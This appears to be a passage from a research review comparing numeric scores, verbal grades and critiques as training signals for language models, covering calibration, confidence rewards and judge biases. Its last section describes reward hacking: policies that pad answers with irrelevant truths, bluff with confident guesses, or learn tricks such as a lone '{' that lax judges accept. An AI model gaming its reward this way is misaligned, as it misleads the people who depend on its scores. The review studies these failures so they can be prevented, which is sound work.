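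The policy first writes a group of answers, and the judge gives each one a reward and a critique. GOLF then puts all the failed answers and their critiques into one prompt, and the policy uses it to write a group of revisions. If hardly any of the original answers succeeded, a successful revision replaces one of the failures. Suppose all eight answers in a group had a reward of 0, and a revision with a reward of 1 replaces one of them. The group's average reward is now 0.125. GOLF subtracts this average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the revision has an advantage of +0.875 and the seven remaining failures have −0.125 each. The policy also trains on the task of revising, so its revisions get better over time.

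Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots. The baselines used GRPO with different rewards from the same judge, Qwen3-235B. One baseline, Critique-GRPO, also used critiques, but based each revision on a single answer and its critique. The scores are averages over six measures of chat and writing quality, graded by GPT-4o.

| Reward and feedback | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
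|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a rubric for each prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Win or loss against a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Win or loss, plus critiques of single answers (Critique-GRPO) | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Win or loss, plus critiques of the whole group (GOLF) | 50.2 | 69.3 |

One of the six scores behind GOLF's Llama average of 50.2 looks wrong. It is a length-corrected win rate of 69.7%, but the same model's uncorrected rate was 53.4%, and the two rates were close for most other models. Without that measure, GOLF still clearly leads the best baseline, averaging 46.3 to its 40.9. For Qwen3, the stronger starting model, the lead is only about two points.

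Critique-GRPO added critiques to the win-or-loss reward and gained one point with Llama and nothing with Qwen3. GOLF used the same kind of critiques, so the rest of its design must account for much of its success. Still, removing the critiques from GOLF lowered its results on open-ended requests by 18.9%, while removing the other failed attempts lowered them by 12.2%. In maths, removing the other attempts lowered results more than removing the critiques did, by 6.6% compared with 4.9%. GOLF also did much better when it inserted revisions only into failing groups than when it inserted them everywhere.

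On maths problems with checkable answers, GOLF raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition to 58.5%, compared with 55.1% for GRPO. However, the two runs did not have equal access to the solutions. GOLF's judge saw the correct answer before writing its critique, and a critique can give away part of the solution. GRPO's reward used the correct answers only to mark the policy's attempts right or wrong.

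Huang and colleagues report that GRPO needed about 2.2 times as many training steps as GOLF to reach the same quality on open-ended requests. But each GOLF step takes more computation, because the policy writes and the judge scores a second group of answers. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off for recommendations. Training with scores alone took about 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same reward as training with verbal feedback, but the whole training run took 1.47 times as long with verbal feedback. If the extra time was spread evenly over the steps, verbal feedback cut the time needed to reach that reward by a little under a quarter.

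### Pointing to the faulty lines

GRPO normally treats all tokens in an answer alike. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written diagnoses to correct this for a model that builds interactive web applications. A judge checks each application against a list of required behaviours, describes every failure and identifies the code that probably caused it.

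Training converts these diagnoses into token weights and never includes them in the policy's input. When an application scores below its group's average, the tokens of the faulty code count three times as much as usual in the update, and closely related code counts one and a half times as much. When an application scores above the average despite some faults, the faulty code keeps its normal weight and the rest counts 1.2 times as much.

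| Training, from the same starting model | Applications that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Reward of 1 if every requirement is met, otherwise 0 | 27.0% |
| Graded reward | 33.0% |
| Graded reward, with all diagnosed faults pushed down | 37.0% |
| Graded reward, with diagnoses as weights | 41.3% |

The graded reward gives partial credit, first for code that runs and then for each requirement it meets. It improved results by 6 points over the all-or-nothing reward, and adding the diagnoses improved them by another 8.3. Penalizing every diagnosed fault, even in an application that was better than its alternatives, removed about half of the gain from the diagnoses.

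Comparing the graded reward with and without weights keeps the starting model, the reward and the basic algorithm constant, which few of the other experiments do. The result suggests that information about where the fault lies helped, rather than language itself, since the policy ultimately received only numbers. But the weights also make some updates larger overall. A run with the same weights on randomly chosen lines would have shown how much of the gain came from finding the right lines.

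*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) obtained similar detail from ordinary preference pairs, without any new judgments, by training the reward model to write text instead of a score. The model learns to produce the chosen answer whether it is given the rejected answer or the chosen one. Its output is therefore a corrected answer, not a critique.

Training then compares the policy's answer with the correction. Each token before the first difference gets +1. From there on, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written a different token there, and 0 otherwise. If the policy writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the correction ends in "Canberra", the words before "Sydney" get +1 and "Sydney" gets −1.

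In safety training of a 2-billion-parameter model, PPO with an ordinary reward model reached a win rate of 59% against the starting model, with GPT-4 as the judge. With the new reward model, the win rate was 71% when Zhou and colleagues added up the token rewards into one number per answer, and 88% when each token kept its own reward. The order was the same for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 60%, 64% and 81%. Learning to write corrections seems to have improved the reward model, and rewarding tokens individually seems to have helped further.

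### What the judge and the learner need

Critiques help only if they are right about the answer in question. When Chen and colleagues gave their recommendation model reviews of the suggested product that the customer simulator had written for a different customer, the model did worse than with no verbal feedback. Reviews from a less accurate simulator also hurt performance. The two-phrase feedback had neither helped nor harmed, so the detail that makes critiques useful also makes them more misleading when they are wrong.

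The judge's criteria must also suit the material. Cui and colleagues used a rubric for general prose to grade code as well. In one critique typical of the lowest grade, the judge objected that the text was "a code snippet, not a written pre-training document". On the code tests, the models did best with the label "medium-low" in the prompt, and did worse with "high" than with any of the middle grades. Only about 3.5% of the code had earned the top grade, and much of that code was formulaic. Cui and colleagues suggest that the mismatch also explains why critiques lowered the MBPP score, although critiques still helped on HumanEval.

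The labels changed the model's style as well as the quality of its work. When the prompt included the label "high", the model trained on mixed text used longer, more descriptive function names. In 58% of its programs, the function name differed from the one MBPP's tests call, compared with 4% when the prompt had no label. These programs failed even when their logic was sound, so the researchers added the required name to the prompt.

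Finally, the learner has to be able to use the text. How well it can do so varies widely in *critique fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate critiques of given answers. When Luo and colleagues applied it to their short critiques from GPT-5-nano, average maths accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Huang and colleagues used better critiques and a stronger starting model, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 28.0% to 46.8%, though GRPO reached 55.1%. Feedback prediction uses almost the same loss, but Song and colleagues combined it with a reward for solving the problem and got their best maths results. A likely reason is that a model trained only to comment on solutions can stop writing them, and the reward prevents this.

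Training can also improve or weaken a model's ability to act on advice. Huang and colleagues gave models a checklist of what a good answer should contain and asked them to revise their first attempt. Llama 3.1 8B satisfied the whole checklist in 32% of cases before training. This rose to 43% after GRPO, which trains on scores alone, and to 57% after GOLF, which includes practice at revision. On legal questions, however, GRPO lowered the rate from 49% to 45%.

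## Which is better calibrated, a verbal grade or a numeric score?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Calibration is harder to define for a judge's grade, because someone must first decide what the grade should correspond to. A score of 8 out of 10, for example, could be compared with the average score from a panel of people. A verbal grade such as "good" usually also has to be converted to a number, because the standard methods for correcting calibration work only on numbers, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) points out. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to convert phrases about confidence: people can assign a value to each phrase, a small set of labelled examples can supply the values, or another language model can infer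 a value from the context. A verbal grade may therefore look badly calibrated only because the conversion is poor.

Even a perfectly calibrated judge does not guarantee a well-calibrated policy, because grades can match the quality of answers without making the policy's expressed confidence match how often it is right.

### Agreement between people and models on three scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks and ranged from pairs of similar sentences to chatbot answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale allowed distinctions as fine as the 0–100 scale did.

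The measure of agreement was the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which compares how much the answers differ from each other with how much the raters disagree about them:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Suppose people give three answers average scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the models give them 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation is 1, although the models score every answer a point too high. The variance between answers is 1, the variance between raters is 0.5, and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The ICC is therefore lower when a judge is too generous or too harsh, even if it ranks the answers correctly.

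| Scale | ICC between the average person and the average model | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was best on 0–5 and worst on 0–10, but the differences are small. By a rough calculation, each ICC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 with 150 items, so the lead of 0–5 over 0–100 could easily be chance. The order also changed with the material, and 0–10 was the best scale for chatbot answers from MT-Bench, where its ICC was 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0–5. The type of task mattered far more than the scale, as the ICC on 0–5 rose to 0.905 for sentence similarity.

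Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, got a different result with ten newer models. They compared the models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity with human ratings on a 1–7 scale. Ratings given on a 0–1 or 0–100 scale were slightly closer to the human ratings than those given on a 1–7 or −3 to 3 scale. After rescaling to 1–7, the average error was 0.44 points for the first two scales and 0.55 for the other two. The result does not directly conflict with that of Li and colleagues, whose human raters used all three of their scales rather than only one. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the same numeric range is best in every setting.

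Both studies used only numeric scales, so the advantage of the 0–5 scale does not show that five verbal grades would match human judgments better than a numeric score.

### Digits have meanings of their own

A model's numeric scores can depend on the range it is given, even after rescaling, which suggests that digits are not only names for levels of quality. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers with the same criteria on thirteen numeric ranges, then rescaled the scores to 0–100. On the other ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The range affected scores more on tasks that called for more judgment, such as grading writing, than on tasks with checkable answers.

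Some unusual ranges caused much larger changes. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7. One likely reason is that the judge gave excellent answers a round 7, which converts to only 80 out of 100 when the maximum is 7.2. No developer would choose such a scale, but the result shows that a judge can give some numbers more often for reasons unrelated to the answer.

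People also read meaning into digits. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) summarises two questionnaire experiments on this. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues kept the same words at both ends of a scale and changed only the numbers. Respondents chose the lower half less often when the scale ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. The negative numbers made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the quality being rated instead of its absence. In 2007, Tourangeau and colleagues found that numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

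Language models show a similar effect. When Jo and colleagues tested five models on sixteen numeric scales, ratings of toxicity changed the most, especially when the scale included negative numbers. Toxicity has no natural opposite, so −3 is an odd score for "not toxic". Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on the scale from −3 to 3. They suggest that the models treated zero as neutral, although it stood for a medium level of toxicity.

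These questionnaire experiments compare one set of numbers with another, not words with numbers. The closest evidence that Jo and colleagues report compares scales with a few ordered steps, such as 1 to 5, with continuous scales. Studies found that the two produce different ratings, but did not find either consistently more reliable or valid.

### When the words and the digits conflict

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge follows the words of a rubric or its numbers. The normal version uses "5 = Excellent" and the reversed version uses "1 = Excellent", with every description unchanged. Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it back to the normal scale. The researchers also ran the normal version twice, because a judge does not always repeat its own scores. The table shows how often the scores matched exactly on a set of summaries.

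| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |

Reversal barely affected some judges, but it changed a quarter of GPT-4o mini's scores by more than the usual variation. Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 pairings of seven judges with five benchmarks. In 25 of those 34, the drop exceeded two percentage points and its confidence interval excluded zero.

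The experiment shows that digits can override the words that define them. It is weaker evidence about normal use, because higher numbers mean better in most ratings in a model's training data, and the judge may err only when the scale reverses this convention. Averaging the normal and reversed scores brought them closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, which suggests that normal scores are somewhat distorted too. But part of the gain may come from averaging two judgments.

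A judge that answers "excellent" cannot confuse one digit with another, but the audit did not test such a judge. Other work supports moving away from ordinary digits but does not show that quality words are better. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends labeling grades with letters or Roman numerals because they improved the judges' performance. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges overuse certain numbers, and that this bias is weak or absent before alignment training. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato et al., 2026) corrects for the bias by asking the model for random numbers, then lowering the probability of those it produces too often. Models may overuse "good" in the same way, and correcting that would require a verbal equivalent of this method.

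### The same descriptions as a choice or a score

The closest comparison of the two forms is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). They tested two models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Using the same verbal descriptions of the levels, they read each model's probabilities in two ways. One takes the most probable description, and the other averages the level numbers, weighted by probability, and rounds the result.

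Suppose a judge gives "poor" a probability of 0.40, "fair" 0.25 and "good" 0.35. The most probable label is "poor". If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the probability-weighted average is 1.95, which rounds to "fair".

Averaging made Jev significantly more accurate on four of seven sets of human ratings with ordered levels, and significantly less accurate on none. It made the Decider significantly more accurate on two sets and significantly less accurate on two. The human ratings were usually rounded averages over several raters, which may favour averaging. These results measure how often the judge chose the right level, not whether its confidence in that level was justified.

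In *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) train a regression model to correct a judge's score using both the score and the judge's written reasons for it.

### Bunched scores and earlier scores

In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), four commercial models graded 597 clock drawings, a common test for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0, for a drawing that is not recognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The sample contained about equally many drawings at each level, but the models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s, even though the prompt described every level in words. The pattern persisted when GPT-5 saw 30 graded examples, five for each score, and when the researchers removed the medical terms.

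A judge that bunches its scores near the middle of the scale can still be well calibrated. If a drawing is equally likely to deserve 3 or 5, a score of 4 minimises the expected squared error. Drawings that deserve a 5 will then average less than 5, even though the judge has made the best use of the available information. However, an image model trained on human-graded drawings matched the spread of the human scores much better, so strong bunching is avoidable with these drawings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges' ratings of free-text answers instead bunched near the top of the scale, with frequent ties.

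Earlier grades can also influence judges. If an answer goes through several rounds of revision, its last score may stay in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested this on 20 fixed texts with eight models. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and included an earlier score, drawn at random from below 4 on a 0–5 scale. This lowered the average score for seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.41 for GPT-4.1. The prompt also gave the attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

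Earlier judgments can also bias verbal labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort messages from a company's compliance system into three categories. On messages that an older model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. Of the messages that the older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the wrong label and 11.3% when it saw it. An instruction to ignore earlier judgments prevented the loss of accuracy in the first group, but it did not reduce the effect on numeric scores. The tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence that labels are easier to protect from this bias.

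How much a judge's calibration errors matter depends on the training method. GRPO cancels out uniform harshness or compression in the scores for a prompt. But if a judge gives 4 both to answers that deserve 4 and to answers that deserve 5, the scores don't reward improvement from one level to the other. Conditional training with fixed verbal grades is more sensitive to the overall level of the grades, because a judge that almost never assigns "excellent" leaves few training examples with that label. Sorting scores into quantiles, as *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* does, avoids this problem.

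### Why a perfect judge can still train a model to bluff

Now suppose the judge always grades answers correctly, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.3, while "I don't know" gets 0. The policy therefore gets more reward on average by guessing, even when the guess is unlikely to be right.

GRPO makes the same comparison within a group. If a group contains nine guesses, three of them right, and one "I don't know", the average reward is 0.3, so "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong guess. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident an answer sounds, so training doesn't discourage wild guesses written with complete certainty.

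The table shows how the average reward changes with the rule.

| Rule | Guess that is right 30% of the time | Answer that is right 90% of the time | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 if the answer contains no error, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

Under the second rule, guessing increases the expected reward only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. A larger penalty raises this threshold, for instance to 75% if a wrong answer scores −3. But the developer has to choose a single threshold for all questions, and the policy still has no incentive to distinguish between answers above it, such as ones it is 55% and 95% sure of when the threshold is 50%.

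The third rule has only two labels, like the first, but defines the passing one as "contains no error". "I don't know" contains no error, so it always passes and gets a higher reward on average than an answer that is right 99% of the time. Training then favors abstaining on almost everything, unless another part of the reward favors useful answers or a KL penalty limits how far the policy changes. The binary factuality experiment in the next section has this problem.

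The definition of the label matters just as much in conditional training, so verbal feedback does not remove the incentive to bluff. For example, a reference model might guess 80% of the time on a set of questions, get 30% of those guesses right, and say "I don't know" the other 20% of the time. If the passing label is "correct", only the right guesses receive it. On new questions where the policy can't tell good guesses from bad ones, it will then always guess and still be right only 30% of the time. If the label is "contains no error", abstentions pass too. Right guesses make up 24% of all answers and abstentions 20%, so about 45% of the passing examples are abstentions, and the policy will say "I don't know" about that often.

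### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. They then subtract a *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

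p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

For the 30% guess, the model receives an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.4 if it claims certainty. "I don't know" receives 0 if the judge counts it as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The reward therefore still slightly favours guessing over abstaining, but it removes the incentive for the model to overstate its confidence. A reader or another program can then decide when a confidence of 0.3 is too low to act on.

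The Brier score belongs to a family called *proper scoring rules*, for which the true probability is always the best one to state. Not every member works here. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest 30% guess earns:

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.31

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if its stated confidence is 0, so the policy would do better by deliberately answering wrongly and admitting it. Damani and colleagues show that scoring rules with a suitable bound avoid this. The theorem describes an ideal optimiser, and real training may not find the strategy of answering wrongly on purpose. *LoVeC* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence in long answers, found a logarithmic reward more effective than the alternatives it tested because that reward heavily penalises confident mistakes.

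For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration using *expected calibration error*, for which 0 is best. To calculate it, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

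| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right/wrong reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Right/wrong reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The error of 0.37 under the right/wrong reward is what a model with 63% accuracy would get if it always reported 100% confidence. On maths problems, the Brier term reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

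A model that is right 62% of the time could reach zero calibration error by always stating 62%, so a low error doesn't show that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The policy trained with the Brier term gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But its Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.24 it would have got by always stating 62%. It had mostly learned how often it was right overall, and had partly learned which answers were right.

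The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it was not trained to state a confidence. The separate confidence model is a fairer comparison. It came close to the Brier-trained policy, but using it requires running a second large model.

### Confidence in words

The policy could also output its confidence in words, if each phrase stands for a fixed probability. Suppose five phrases stand for 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The nearest phrase is never more than 0.1 away from the true probability, so using phrases instead of exact numbers lowers the average reward by at most 0.1², or 0.01. The Brier term would therefore work almost as well with phrases.

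Choosing a number for each verbal expression of probability is hard. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, which found that groups of people broadly agree on what most of them mean, but not on "possible". Other research found that people translate negatively worded phrases into numbers less precisely. A policy might use "unlikely" for a 10% probability, while its reader takes it to mean 30%.

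Experiments comparing verbal grades with numeric scores give mixed results. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration generally got worse when models had to state an exact probability, such as 0.95, instead of choosing from a set of ranges. Reasoning models were also better calibrated than other models when they used only phrases such as "almost certain". These experiments used prompting and did not train the models on either format.

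*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to express their confidence in words or numbers. Numbers scored slightly higher, but the paper suggests that this may be because words need an extra conversion before scoring. It concludes that neither form is much harder to learn. The experiment did not compare verbal and numeric grades from a judge.

### From the judge's confidence to the policy's

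In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) study how a judge's calibration affects training. Their judge labels each maths answer "correct" or "incorrect", but the reward is the probability it assigns to "correct". They average this probability over both orders of the two options and adjust it with a formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers. Using the probability preserves the judge's uncertainty, whereas the label alone would give the same reward to answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95.

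They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with a form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward matters. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% from training with the known answers. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points. On the policy's own answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that was based on the same language model but used ordinary next-token probabilities.

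A better-calibrated judge did not clearly produce a better policy, and Agnihotri and Kapoor list the hypothesis covering this comparison as only partly supported. Their judge also became overconfident when they trained on problems that the starting model usually failed. It gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Both researchers work at the company that built the judge.

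The experiment measures how often the trained policy is right, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. It also doesn't train a policy on the words "correct" and "incorrect" alone. It is still unknown whether verbal grades or numeric scores produce the better-calibrated model, because no published experiment appears to have trained one policy on each, using the same judge, and compared their calibration.

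## Which signal is easier for a model to game?

A judge's small errors matter more in training than in ordinary grading, because training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a language-model judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise averages out over many answers, but bias doesn't, because it comes from features the policy can learn to produce, such as length, flattery or a claim that the answer is correct. In these terms, reward hacking occurs when training increases this bias instead of improving the answers.

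Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied reward gaming in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recounts that as a policy kept raising its score from a small model, its score from the large model rose at first but then often fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

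### What fine and coarse signals reward

Suppose four answers to the same prompt are equally good, and a judge scores them 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 because the last one sounds more confident. GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. It would give the same advantages if the last answer had scored 10, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the judge could only give whole points, all four answers would score 7 and the confident tone would not affect training.

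Rounding doesn't always help. Scores of 7.4, 7.4, 7.4 and 7.5 round to 7, 7, 7 and 8, which brings back the +1.73. If scores are spread evenly along the scale, a tone that adds 0.1 points moves one answer in ten over a rounding boundary. Each of those answers gains a whole point, so the average gain is still 0.1. Coarse grades remove the incentive to use that tone only if the scores of equally good answers cluster together and the rounding boundaries fall between clusters.

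Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, analyse this favourable case, assuming that quality comes in distinct levels and that bias shifts a score by less than half the distance between two levels. Under these assumptions, a reward model always ranks a better answer above a worse one, but it gives different scores to equally good answers, which they call *oversensitivity*. Ignoring small gaps in score only partly fixes this. If training treats scores within two thirds of a level as tied, it recognises 89% of the true ties but misses 22% of the differences between neighbouring levels. With two levels of quality and a cut-off halfway between them, a pass/fail label makes neither mistake.

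Real reward models can score a wrong answer above a correct one. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won a title there that year. Jack Sock, who did not win one, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. Any cut-off that passes Farah also passes Sock, so converting the scores to coarser grades cannot correct the ranking.

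Coarse labels also give little guidance to a policy that is far from the boundary between one label and the next. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, compares a right/wrong reward to "two flat plateaus with a cliff between them". Partial credit gives the policy guidance between those extremes, but the policy may earn more credit without getting better. In one of the guide's cases, training a search agent only on how much its answer overlapped with the correct one led to a flood of tool calls and then to collapse.

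Finally, a policy can learn a trick that gets its answers accepted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with judges that could only accept or reject answers. Some of the judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The policy almost never wrote these unprompted, so the researchers first taught it to write them occasionally. They also used no KL penalty. A trick then took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, a trick that passes is often the only success in its group, so its advantage is about 2.6 times what it would be on an easy problem.

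In all 12 cases, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest product of how often the policy wrote it before training and how often the judge accepted it. One judge accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy learned to game it, although it graded no more finely than the other judges.

### A reward for making no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a coarse reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They used GRPO with a KL penalty to reduce factual errors in two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training prompts were real chatbot requests that called for facts. For each answer, a 32-billion-parameter model read passages from relevant web pages and looked for contradictions. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one error received the same reward as an answer with ten.

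They compared this with two finer rewards. VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims and bases the reward on the share of claims that the passages support. A general judge scores the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10.

The first column of figures in the table is the share of wrong claims in long answers, averaged over two tests. The second is the share of short questions that the model answers wrongly when it may reply "I don't know". AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, and its win rate includes a correction for length.

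| Model and reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| 8B, quality score from 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| 8B, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| 8B, no contradiction found | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| 4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| 4B, quality score from 0 to 10 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3% |
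| 4B, share of supported claims | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
| 4B, no contradiction found | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

The binary reward removed the most errors from both models. It lowered the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate by only 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 22.8% for VeriScore. The gap was narrower for the smaller model, where VeriScore lowered the win rate by about 8% and the binary reward raised it by about 3%.

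Training on the quality score made long answers less accurate. In one example, Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in an answer, and the judge raised its score by just 0.1. The judge's scores depended far more on detail than on accuracy, so removing errors added little to the policy's reward.

VeriScore has a different weakness, which is that a model can raise its score by adding obvious truths. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten gets 0.8. Adding ten obvious truths makes it 18 out of 20, or 0.9, although both errors are still there. The binary reward for the padded answer is still 0. Chen and colleagues report that the policy trained on VeriScore added true but irrelevant statements and also made vague, general claims.

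The claims that the policy trained on the binary reward dropped were mostly incorrect. In its biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the policy learned to abstain. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about famous and obscure people and things, which it had rarely done before. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By these figures, it gave about 2 fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 5 fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones per hundred. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

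This improvement comes more from what the label means than from its coarseness. "I don't know" can pass under the label, but it contains no claims for VeriScore to count as supported.

Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps because the models were getting worse at other tasks, but typically ran the others for about 2,000. The extra training may explain part of the binary reward's lead in accuracy, but it also makes the steady AlpacaEval score more impressive.

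### Does coarseness explain the result?

The binary reward checks the whole answer for contradictions, while VeriScore checks whether each claim is supported. Chen and colleagues ran three more variants that help separate the effects of these differences.

The first changes only the granularity, converting VeriScore into a pass/fail label with a cut-off at 0.5. The policy's general quality still suffered, so a coarse label is not enough by itself. However, the cut-off was lenient. An answer with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding three platitudes brings it to seven out of thirteen, which passes. A cut-off at 1 would have been closer to the "no errors" rule.

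In the second variant, the same verifier used the same passages but gave a score from 0 to 10 instead of a binary verdict. The policy learned to write in styles that the verifier favoured, so the binary signal did better here. But the instructions also changed. They asked the verifier how confident it was that the answer contained no error, and scores of 8, 9 and 10 all meant "very confident". A policy could therefore raise an error-free answer from 8 to 10 by making it look more convincing, whereas the same answer would already get the full reward under the binary rule.

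The third variant rewarded the share of claims that the passages did not contradict. The policy then produced correct statements that were less relevant to the question. Checking for contradictions instead of support was evidently not enough to prevent gaming either, because padding could still raise the share.

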